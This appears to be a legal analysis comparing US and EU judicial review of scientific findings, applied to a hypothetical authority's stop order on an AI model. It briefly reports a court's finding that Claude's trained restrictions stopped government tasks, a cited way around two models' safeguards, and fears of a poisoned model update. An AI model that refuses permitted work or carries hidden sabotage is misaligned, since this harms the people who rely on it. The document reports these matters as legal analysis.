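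Justice Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, treated this complaint as two questions: whether the agency had changed an existing position and, if so, whether it had acknowledged the change, given good reasons for it and considered people who had seriously relied on the old position. The new reasons do not have to be better than the old ones. Alito found that the FDA's guidance on scientific evidence had been too noncommittal for its decisions to contradict it. He also accepted the agency's assurance that it had not applied an internal memo under which the lack of a trial or long-term study was a "fatal flaw". He would have questioned that assurance only on a strong showing of bad faith.

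The ruling gives agencies some reason to keep their guidance vague. *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that the Court did not decide whether the doctrine covers nonbinding guidance, so the ruling may protect agencies even when their guidance is specific.

The FDA no longer disputed that it had made a mistake by urging manufacturers to submit marketing plans showing how they would keep their products away from minors and then leaving the plans unread "for the sake of efficiency". It argued that the error was harmless, meaning that it did not justify overturning the decision. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had backed the manufacturers, reports in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) that the FDA based this argument on having read very similar plans from other companies and rejected their products anyway.

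The Court told the appeals court to reconsider the question and said that a remand may be unnecessary if an error had no bearing on the procedure or substance of a decision. But as The Regulatory Review notes, an agency cannot always avoid a remand by showing that it would reach the same result again. So if the joint lab's authority never read the development side's evidence, it might have to reconsider its stop order even if it was sure it would issue the same order again.

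### Cancelling, keeping or suspending the order

When a challenge succeeds, US courts commonly vacate, or cancel, the decision and remand the matter. Hickman and colleagues compare vacatur to a universal injunction because it protects everyone the decision affected, not just the party that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted universal injunctions but did not decide whether courts may vacate agency decisions under section 706.

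A court can also remand without vacatur, which leaves the decision in force while the agency fixes it. In *Allied-Signal v. NRC*, a 1993 dispute over nuclear licensing fees, a federal appeals court set out the test that judges still use. They weigh how serious the flaw is, and so how much doubt it casts on the result, against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause in the meantime.

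This remedy would suit some flawed stop orders. If the trial was sound but the authority did not explain why "substantial" means doubling, the court could keep the order in force and give the authority a month to do so. Vacating the order would let the lab finish a training run that the authority might have good grounds to forbid. The case for keeping the order would be much weaker if the comparison group was so badly chosen that nobody could infer any uplift.

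A US agency's decision normally remains in force until the court rules, unless the challenger obtains a stay, a temporary suspension. Judges consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, whether a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies. In *Ohio*, the EPA pointed to cleaner air in downwind states, while the challengers cited costs of hundreds of millions of dollars or more that they could never recover. The majority found both sides' claims strong, so it based its decision on who was likely to win the case.

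The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan* called it alarming that the Court was deciding important public health questions without full briefing. Gorsuch had pointed to more than 400 pages of briefs, an hour of argument and months of deliberation. The Federalist Society's *Ohio v. EPA* concluded that most justices now seem to be watching closely for EPA mistakes.

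A request to suspend the lab's stop order could easily go the same way. The development side would point to idle computers and lost months, and the authority would point to the danger of further training. If the judges could not rank these harms, they would have to predict the outcome of the appeal after only a quick review of a technical record. The charter's drafters could reduce the risk of a rushed prediction by stating how much weight judges should give the danger, or by setting a short deadline for the full decision.

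### Should judges defer most when the science is hardest?

Scholars call the approach of *Baltimore Gas* "super deference". One argument for it is that judges are most likely to go wrong on questions where even the experts are unsure. Another is that if courts demanded proof that nobody could yet supply, agencies could not act on new dangers until it was too late.

The law professor Emily Hammond Meazell criticised this approach in *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation of Agency Science* (2011). Decisions at the frontier of science usually combine evidence with a choice about how much risk to accept, and an agency that expects little scrutiny of its science can present the whole decision as scientific. A judge who could not run an experiment can still notice a missing step in the agency's reasoning. Meazell saw generalist judges as useful translators,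 because an agency that has to explain its reasoning clearly to them also makes it clearer to the public.

Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule took nearly the opposite view in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016). Agencies have limited time, money and information, so they may have good reason to stop investigating before they have an answer, or to pick one of several equally defensible numbers without being able to show it is best. Gersen and Vermeule think courts should accept such decisions. They regard *Baltimore Gas* as typical of the Supreme Court's practice and *State Farm* as an outlier.

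One reply is that *State Farm* already allows such decisions. White accepted that agencies must often act before the data settle a question, and he faulted NHTSA for not explaining why it had done so. The joint lab's authority could satisfy both sides by writing that a trial of 200 novices would take four months and that training will finish in six weeks. The disagreement matters more for the authority's choice of doubling. Gersen and Vermeule could defend it by saying that the authority needed some number. Meazell's argument suggests that a reviewer should ask why the authority chose doubling rather than tripling, because the choice is partly a policy one.

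### The stop order under the four grounds

If the development side challenges the stop order before an appeal body that applies *State Farm*, the authority's best protection is a written decision that addresses each ground in advance.

The authority should list the factors it considered and tie each one to the charter, to show that it relied only on permitted factors. The charter makes uplift to novices the trigger, so the authority may not stop a model because a member state fears competition from it. An appeal body that followed *Wages* would rarely ask whether the stated reasons were the real ones, but a leaked message from that state's government could provide the strong showing of bad faith that the e-cigarette makers lacked. The authority should therefore also record its contacts with member states.

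The authority's greatest danger is probably leaving out an important aspect of the problem, as NHTSA did. If it fears what outsiders would do with the model, it must explain why it halted training instead of only forbidding release. It might answer that thieves could steal the finished model. It must also respond to the development side's serious objections, such as a complaint that the novices without the model should have had today's AI tools. If it wrote only that it had "taken note" of this complaint, it would repeat the EPA's mistake. It would not have to discuss every possible trial design.

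The authority's explanation must also match its evidence. With so few novices, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.75 runs from about 1.05 to 7.2. The trial is reasonable evidence of some uplift and weaker evidence of a doubling. On the same rough calculation, assuming no prior view of the effect's size, the chance that the true ratio is above two is about three in four. If the authority wrote that the trial had "proved" a doubling, it would be overstating the evidence. It could defend saying that a doubling is more likely than not, if it also explained why that level of certainty is enough. It should mention any earlier trial that found no uplift and explain why it gave that trial less weight.

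A reviewing body is unlikely to reject an order based on 11 successes against 4 as wholly implausible. The order would be easier to challenge if the authority based it on predictions of real attacks, which the trial did not test. The written decision should explain each inference from the graded plans to the finding of "substantial uplift" and claim nothing beyond that finding. If the authority had required a tripling for earlier models, it would also have to acknowledge and explain the change.

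Under *Chenery*, the authority must have all of this ready when it issues the order, which is difficult if the danger seems immediate. In a *State Farm* footnote, White wrote that NHTSA had enough justification to suspend its rule while it reconsidered, though not enough to rescind it. Similarly, the authority could first halt the model for a few weeks on a short statement of the danger, and use that time to answer objections and write the full finding.

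## How have US courts reviewed government findings about AI risk?

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed government findings that an AI company was a security risk. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because of its model Claude. Congress created that label to keep compromised technology out of government systems. The department applied it under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One court ruled for Anthropic in August, and the other for the department in September.

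### From a contract dispute to a security finding

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires on its own. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

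Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to apply the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to military work. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March.

The first statute, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic challenged that designation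 there and the section 3252 designation in California.

### Four pages written after the announcement

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He dated it 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the outcome. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

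Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but he identified no technical means of doing so. Anthropic offered evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government did not contest this evidence. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had shown it the memorandum beforehand.

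The government's reasons then shifted. On 17 March Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In later briefs the government's lawyers relied on the danger that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. They conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that Anthropic stood out because the department no longer trusted it, partly due to its hostile conduct in the press.

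Section 3252 also requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none were available but did not explain why, and he sent congressional committees six identical letters without the required discussion. The obvious lesser measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government replied in court that ending its purchases would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned that concern in his memorandum, so by the logic of *Chenery* the government could not rely on it in court.

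The government argued that the court should be "most deferential", a phrase from *Baltimore Gas*, because predicting supply chain risk lay within the department's special expertise. Lin answered that "even according maximum deference" Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition, which she read as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Nobody had given a reason to suspect that a company openly insisting on its contract terms would turn to secret sabotage. She separately held that the designation was arbitrary, relying on the *State Farm* grounds and on evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

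On pretext, Lin drew on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a cabinet secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the record. In Anthropic's case, Michael had produced the factual basis one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. No agency had documented a supply chain concern in years of working with the company. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defence only days before he called Anthropic a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin admitted the email, which was outside the administrative record, because the record already contained significant evidence of bad faith, and she added that she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

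She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a hearing before acting. The government asked her to send the designation back without cancelling it. She refused, in part because her preliminary injunction had already blocked the designation for five months and the government could not identify any resulting harm. The department remained free to stop using Claude.

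The government did not respond to Anthropic's technical evidence, so Judge Lin never had to choose between competing expert accounts of how Claude works. Her ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a scientific disagreement.

### The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay

The D.C. Circuit first considered the other designation in April, when Anthropic asked for a stay while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Anthropic also pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it.

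Three judges refused the stay on 8 April but agreed to hear the full case quickly. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". Lin had granted her preliminary injunction two weeks earlier, so one designation was blocked while the other stayed in force.

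Despite the refusal, at least one judge on the April panel, Karen LeCraft Henderson, later voted to strike down the designation.

### The majority and the dissent

The same three judges ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the 2018 law. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. There was also a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

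Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the rest of the majority's reasoning. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority considered this irrelevant, since Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department cannot use old versions forever. On lesser measures, the majority held that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude one by one.

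The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but it lets an agency delay both for urgent national security reasons. Anthropic disputed the urgency. According to Anthropic's 2026 appeal brief, the company received the formal determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March. Anthropic then responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had by then argued its case unsuccessfully.

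At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she warned that Anthropic might draw new red lines and said the department chose the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly. The only outside brief on the government's side came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is the best argument for the designation, because a commander whose software won't carry out an order faces the same problem whatever the supplier's motives.

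Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it to require deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. The word would therefore not cover an "honest and upfront" contractor that enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

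Her reading fits the law's purpose better, but the majority could point to a difference in wording, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law refers to an "adversary". Outside critics mostly took her side. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words showed which threats it had in mind. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and saw more uncertainty for contractors.

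### Why did the courts disagree?

The statutes account for much of the difference. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which has the narrower definition. Lin read that law to require a reason to expect covert sabotage, while the majority read the 2018 law to require only a reason to doubt that Claude would do what the department asked. The same facts could meet the majority's standard and fall far short of Lin's.

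The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order, which the government conceded had no basis in law. The breadth of these actions helped persuade her that their aim was punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain, which is easier to explain as a security measure.

Neither point fully explains why the courts read the same evidence so differently. Both courts relied largely on Michael's memorandum, and both asked whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. That is a constitutional question, and it does not depend on how either statute defines risk.

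| Evidence | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's refusals of government tasks | The health agency concerned was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem | The restrictions had stopped government work more than once |
| An Anthropic executive's question about a military operation | Anthropic took no action and told the department it had no objection | The department could not be sure Claude would perform |
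| Hegseth's post of 27 February | He tied the punishment to Anthropic's rhetoric and attitude | Beneath the rhetoric, he was objecting to a refused contract term |
| Continued negotiations | Michael still sought a deal after the designation, so the fear was not genuine | The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay on AI weapons, so his advocacy was not the cause |

The courts also framed the speech issue differently. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive and then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that criticism. The majority saw no causal link. It relied heavily on timing, as the long extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and the department acted only when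 the contract talks collapsed. But Amodei's public refusal and the end of the talks came within a day of each other, so the timing fits either explanation. Henderson did not reach the question, because she thought the statute already decided the case.

The remaining difference is probably deference. The majority gave the department the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous events, while Lin tested each event against the rest of the record. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, written before either final ruling, offers a way to decide which approach fits. The Supreme Court deferred heavily to the president's security judgment in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), a case about entry to the United States, but a year later it rejected a contrived reason in the census case. The article proposes that courts defer to officials' operational judgments, such as which software to trust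 in a weapons system. When officials use a security power to impose a legal penalty, courts should check whether the penalty fits the stated risk and whether the record supports it.

The boycott of Anthropic is clearly a penalty. The exclusion under the 2018 law is harder to classify, because it governs the department's own systems but also limits what contractors may use in their work for it. In the census case, Justice Thomas objected more generally that opponents of a policy can always accuse officials of bad faith, so pretext review could draw judges into every political dispute. Lin's ruling largely avoids this objection, because she found the mismatch in the government's own documents and did not need testimony about Hegseth's private thoughts.

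Both disputes continue. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In California, both sides agreed to pause the government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected the government to appeal against her August ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

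### The Fable and Mythos order

The June order that Perez describes rested on export-control law and cited a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's letter of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using the models and led Anthropic to shut both off for everyone. The government partly eased the order on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June. Because the order concerned what people could do with the models, it was closer to a stop order based on a capability threshold than the Pentagon's designations were.

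A company called Legion LegalTech sued over the order. Export-control law makes such a suit difficult because section 4821 of title 50 exempts the government's export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 706 and its arbitrary-or-capricious test. A challenger therefore cannot rely on the *State Farm* grounds. The 2018 supply chain law is much less restrictive because it allows challenges, though only in a single court.

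Challengers can still bring some claims when the exemption applies. Just Security notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Webster v. Doe* preserved constitutional claims even where the law leaves a national security decision to an agency's discretion. A challenger can also argue that officials had no legal power to issue the order at all. That is hard to prove, and Lin did not accept Anthropic's version of the argument against the president's ban. Had section 4821 applied to the Pentagon's designation, she could not have struck it down as arbitrary, but she could still have made her rulings on free speech and due process.

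Timing was also an obstacle, because a short order can shut down a model and expire before any judge has examined the reasons for it. Courts generally will not decide a challenge to a withdrawn order unless the government could reasonably be expected to issue it again. The June order lasted 18 days. Lin had taken 17 days from the filing of Anthropic's suit to grant a preliminary injunction, and the D.C. Circuit had taken four weeks to refuse a stay.

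### Lessons for a joint lab

None of these cases involved a threshold finding by an independent safety authority. Hegseth was a customer deciding whether to rely on a supplier during a contract dispute. Nobody had set a level of dangerous ability in advance or run a trial to test whether Claude had reached it. The rulings therefore do not show how much weight a court would give to a trial result such as 11 successes against 4.

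They do show the value of a record made before the decision. If the joint lab's authority announced a stop on Friday and wrote its finding on Monday, the development side could argue that the finding was an excuse, even if the trial behind it was good. The authority would be much better protected if it completed its analysis first. It should also not let anyone who negotiates with the lab over money or access write the risk assessment, because Michael's double role made his memorandum easier to attack.

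It would also help to show a draft to the development side, which might point out that the graders had misread a plan or that the novices had used a version of the model nobody intended to keep. In an emergency, the authority may have to hear objections only after the stop. That hearing is worth less if the official who ordered the stop also decides whether to lift it, so the charter should give that decision to someone else.

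Member states would have to act consistently with the finding. If one kept using the stopped model in its ministries, an appeal body could reasonably doubt that the danger was real, as Lin did when the government kept seeking deals with Anthropic. A state with a good reason for an exception, such as testing defences against the model, should put that reason in the record when the stop begins.

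## How do EU courts test a scientific assessment for manifest error?

EU judges, like American ones, interpret legislation for themselves and defer to authorities on complex technical questions. When they defer, they check whether the authority made a "manifest error of assessment", meaning that its evidence cannot plausibly support its conclusion. Companies usually challenge EU decisions in the General Court in Luxembourg, including any that the European Commission makes about them under the EU AI Act. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

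The test goes back to the 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community. Under it, judges could not reassess the economic conditions behind a decision unless the Community's executive had misused its powers or "manifestly failed to observe" the treaty. Judges later applied similar restraint to other complex assessments, including those of medicines and chemicals.

### A microscope and a merger

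In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice set out the duties of an authority that receives this deference. The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan, which would be exempt from customs duty only if no European firm made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The Commission refused the exemption after consulting a group of experts, who thought a Philips microscope was equivalent.

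The Court held the refusal invalid because of how the Commission had reached it, and did not compare the microscopes itself. There was no evidence that the experts knew the relevant fields of chemistry, biology and geography, or had asked anyone who did. The university had no chance to put its case to them, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate. The Court held that an authority must examine all the relevant aspects of the case "carefully and impartially", hear the person affected and give adequate reasons, and that these safeguards matter even more when the authority has wide discretion.

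The later *Tetra Laval* case concerned the evidence itself. In 2001 the Commission prohibited a merger between Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to win customers for Sidel's machines. That prediction depended partly on how quickly drinks would move from cartons to plastic, yet only one of the three independent reports that the Commission cited covered plastic packaging for milk. The General Court annulled the decision, and in 2005 the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal. It told judges to ask five questions about the evidence behind a complex assessment:

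1. Is it factually accurate?
2. Is it reliable?
3. Is it consistent?
4. Does it include all the information needed to assess the situation?
5. Can it support the conclusion drawn from it?

The Court of Justice added that the quality of the evidence is particularly important when a prediction rests on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect. *Baltimore Gas* seems to support less scrutiny of difficult predictions, though the US agency in that case had explained its uncertainties. An EU authority could not safely assume that judges will look less closely because a prediction is difficult.

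### Acting before the risk is proved

Safety authorities often have to act on incomplete evidence, which EU law allows under the precautionary principle. The General Court explained the principle's limits in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, which would make related antibiotics used in hospitals less effective. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council, in which the member states' ministers sit, banned the drug from feed anyway, and Pfizer sued.

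The General Court ruled against Pfizer, holding that an authority may take precautionary measures before a risk is fully apparent, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the concern, even if they do not settle the matter. Independent experts must also have assessed the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow.

The Council also did not have to follow its committee, whose role was to advise on the size of the risk. Politically responsible institutions decide how much risk the public should bear. An authority that rejects its advisers' opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The Council met this requirement by relying on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports from other expert bodies.

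### Forty milligrams of white powder

The dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys, shows how these rules work when a case depends on a single number. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) preferred the weaker label of "suspected" carcinogen. The Commission adopted that label for powders containing at least 1% of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

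ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017) relied mainly on two rat studies. In one, published by Heinrich and colleagues in 1995, female rats breathed air containing about 10 milligrams of the powder per cubic metre for 18 hours a day, five days a week, over two years. Malignant tumours (adenocarcinomas) developed in 13 of 100 exposed rats, compared with 1 of 217 in the control group. The French agency had rated the study's reliability as low, partly because it tested only females and only one concentration, which varied during the study. The committee thought the basic result held despite these weaknesses.

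A more serious objection concerned the amount of dust in the rats' lungs. Cells called macrophages swallow inhaled particles and help clear them. When the cells take in too much, they stop moving, dust builds up and the lung becomes inflamed, which can lead to tumours. If the rats' lungs had stopped clearing dust altogether, their tumours might be poor evidence of a danger to people at more realistic exposures.

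To check, the committee used the researcher Morrow's method. He estimated that a rat's lung macrophages have a total volume of 25 mm³ and that clearance almost ceases once particles fill 60% of it, or 15 mm³. The rats' lungs held about 40 mg of titanium dioxide. The committee converted this weight into a volume using a density of 4.3 mg per mm³, which is correct for a solid particle. Dividing 40 by 4.3 gives 9.3 mm³, or 37% of the macrophages' volume. The committee put it at about 40% and treated the study as below the 60% limit.

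But the particles were only 15 to 40 nanometres across, and particles that small tend to clump together. A clump has gaps in it, so the same weight takes up more space:

| Assumed density | Volume of 40 mg | Share of macrophage volume |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 mg per mm³ (solid particles) | 9.3 mm³ | 37% |
| 3 mg per mm³ (clumps about 30% empty) | 13.3 mm³ | 53% |
| 2.67 mg per mm³ (clumps about 38% empty) | 15 mm³ | 60% |
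| 2.15 mg per mm³ (clumps half empty) | 18.6 mm³ | 74% |

The other study could not easily replace this one, because its rats developed more tumours only at a dose that left about 665 mg in their lungs, which is far over the limit at any of these densities.

The 60% limit was open to question. The committee acknowledged that scientists might not generally accept Morrow's concept, and pointed out that some coal miners had carried as much dust per gram of lung as rats could reach only after their lungs had almost stopped clearing it. The committee could perhaps have argued that the tumours were relevant to people even above the limit. *Review of Lung Particle Overload, Rat Lung Cancer, and the Conclusions* takes the opposite side and calls for authorities to revisit the cancer classification. It quotes the rat study's investigators, who reported tumours "under conditions of marked particle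 loading in the lung."

### Wrong, or only unexplained?

Manufacturers and users of titanium dioxide sued in 2020, and in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) five judges of the General Court annulled the classification. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), they held that the committee had used a density always higher than that of the clumps. They found its conclusion that the overload was acceptable "implausible" because its calculation left out the clumping. The Commission made the same error by adopting the committee's conclusion.

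The General Court's second reason was that titanium dioxide lacked the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer that EU law requires for this classification. The judges took the phrase to mean a property the substance has in and of itself, and they thought the hazard arose only from particles of a certain size and form, in quantities large enough to overload the lungs.

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended that the Court overturn the judgment. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), an analysis from a law firm that advises industry, quotes her remark that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta thought the committee had known about the clumping and had still chosen the standard density, so the General Court had merely disagreed with it. She accepted that the committee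 had not clearly explained its choice, but thought this did not prove that it had ignored a relevant fact. She would have allowed annulment if the choice had been "scientifically impossible".

On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court had overstepped its role. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains that choosing the right density required a scientific assessment, which was not the judges' job. But the Court upheld the annulment because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account. Kila reports that the judges found nothing in the committee's opinion to show that it had considered the clumping when it settled on the standard density. Scientific uncertainty did not excuse the omission, and the wording of the opinion showed that Morrow's calculation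 had played a decisive role. The judges did not rule on the meaning of "intrinsic property", since the annulment did not depend on it.

Two years earlier, in *ECB v. Crédit lyonnais* (2023), the Court of Justice had reversed the General Court outright for a similar excess. French law required Crédit lyonnais to pass part of its customers' regulated savings to a public institution. The bank wanted to leave its claims on that institution out of its leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. The European Central Bank let it exclude only 66% of them. If many savers withdrew money, the bank would have to pay them before it got its own money back, and might have to sell other assets at a loss.

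The General Court doubted that savers would withdraw so much and annulled the refusal. The Court of Justice restored the refusal, holding that the General Court had replaced the central bank's view of the risk with its own. In the titanium dioxide case, the annulment stood despite the same mistake because the judges had also identified an omission in the assessment.

### Can a judge find an omission without judging the science?

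One legal scholar has criticised the August 2025 ruling, arguing that the two inquiries differ only in emphasis. The committee ignored countless other facts that nobody thinks it should have considered, so a judge who calls clumping relevant must already believe that clumps take up more room and that this affects the study's reliability. On this view, the Court of Justice did review the science and should have admitted doing so. The scholar would treat an error as manifest if it defies logic or departs from mainstream science, and would leave real scientific controversies to the experts.

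The criticism is right that relevance is partly a scientific matter, but the distinction is still useful. A judge needs to know very little science to see that density matters here. The committee acknowledged in its opinion that very small particles tend to clump, and its own formula puts the study over the limit at any density below 2.67. To call the committee's conclusion implausible, a judge would have to know how dense the clumps actually were, because at a density of 3 the rats would still have been under the limit. Choosing between 3 and 2.15 takes measurements and an opinion about their quality, which is the kind of decision the Court of Justice reserved for the experts.

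The distinction also affects what the authority may do next. If the General Court's reasoning had stood, the committee could hardly have used a density of 4.3 again. After the Court of Justice's ruling, it could keep that figure if it examined the clumping and gave good reasons. It could also use a lower density and defend the study on other grounds, such as the evidence from coal miners.

It is harder to decide when a scientific body has "considered" a factor. Ćapeta and the Court of Justice reached opposite conclusions on this about the same opinion, because the opinion discussed clumping in one place and used the standard density in another. The US Supreme Court had faced much the same question in *Ohio v. EPA*, where five justices refused to treat the agency's awareness of an objection as an answer to it. If mentioning a problem were enough, an authority could protect any calculation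 by listing its weaknesses and ignoring them. Ćapeta's alternative test, scientific impossibility, would help challengers very little because, as Kila observes, impossibility is extremely difficult to prove.

Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented much of the industry, makes the same point more strongly, warning that Ćapeta's approach would have left authorities unaccountable for "basic errors of science". Mayer Brown (2022) had praised the General Court for having "dived deep into the science" and claimed that no reliable study linked titanium dioxide to cancer, because both rat studies fail when assessed "using the right density". That claim goes beyond the final ruling, which left the right density undecided.

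Public-health campaigners fear the opposite result. foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* calls the ruling contradictory because the Court of Justice faulted the General Court for questioning the scientific method but still upheld the annulment. The group expects more industry challenges. It alleges that companies refused for years to give ECHA adequate information about very small particles, which hampered the assessment. If so, companies could withhold data from an authority and later challenge its assessment for overlooking something. Judges could discourage this by giving little weight to an omission that the challenger helped to cause.

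The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2025) still supports the classification as a precaution. It accepts that scientists disagree about whether people could inhale enough of the powder to develop tumours, but thinks nobody can completely rule this out. The Commission might well be able to defend that position under *Pfizer*, but it lost because its advisers had not examined a known weakness in the study they relied on most. RIVM sensibly concludes that scientific opinions used in regulation need more precise language.

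### Annulment and the time it takes

An EU court that finds a manifest error normally annuls the decision, which makes it void from the start. The court does not replace the decision with its own, though some EU agencies have expert boards of appeal with wider powers. The authority must comply with the judgment and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, fill any legal vacuum the annulment leaves. It may reach the same result if it corrects the error.

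When the General Court annuls a regulation, the annulment takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed or an appeal has failed. The titanium dioxide classification therefore remained in force for more than two and a half years after the court annulled it. An individual decision, such as a stop order addressed to one AI lab, would cease to apply as soon as the court annulled it, unless a judge suspended the annulment.

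EU judges can also temporarily preserve the effects of a measure they annul. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled a freeze on the assets of a man named on a UN terrorism list because the EU had not told him the evidence against him. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the Council could correct the procedure. A court could likewise keep a stop order in place temporarily if the authority had a credible trial to support it but had failed to hear the development side.

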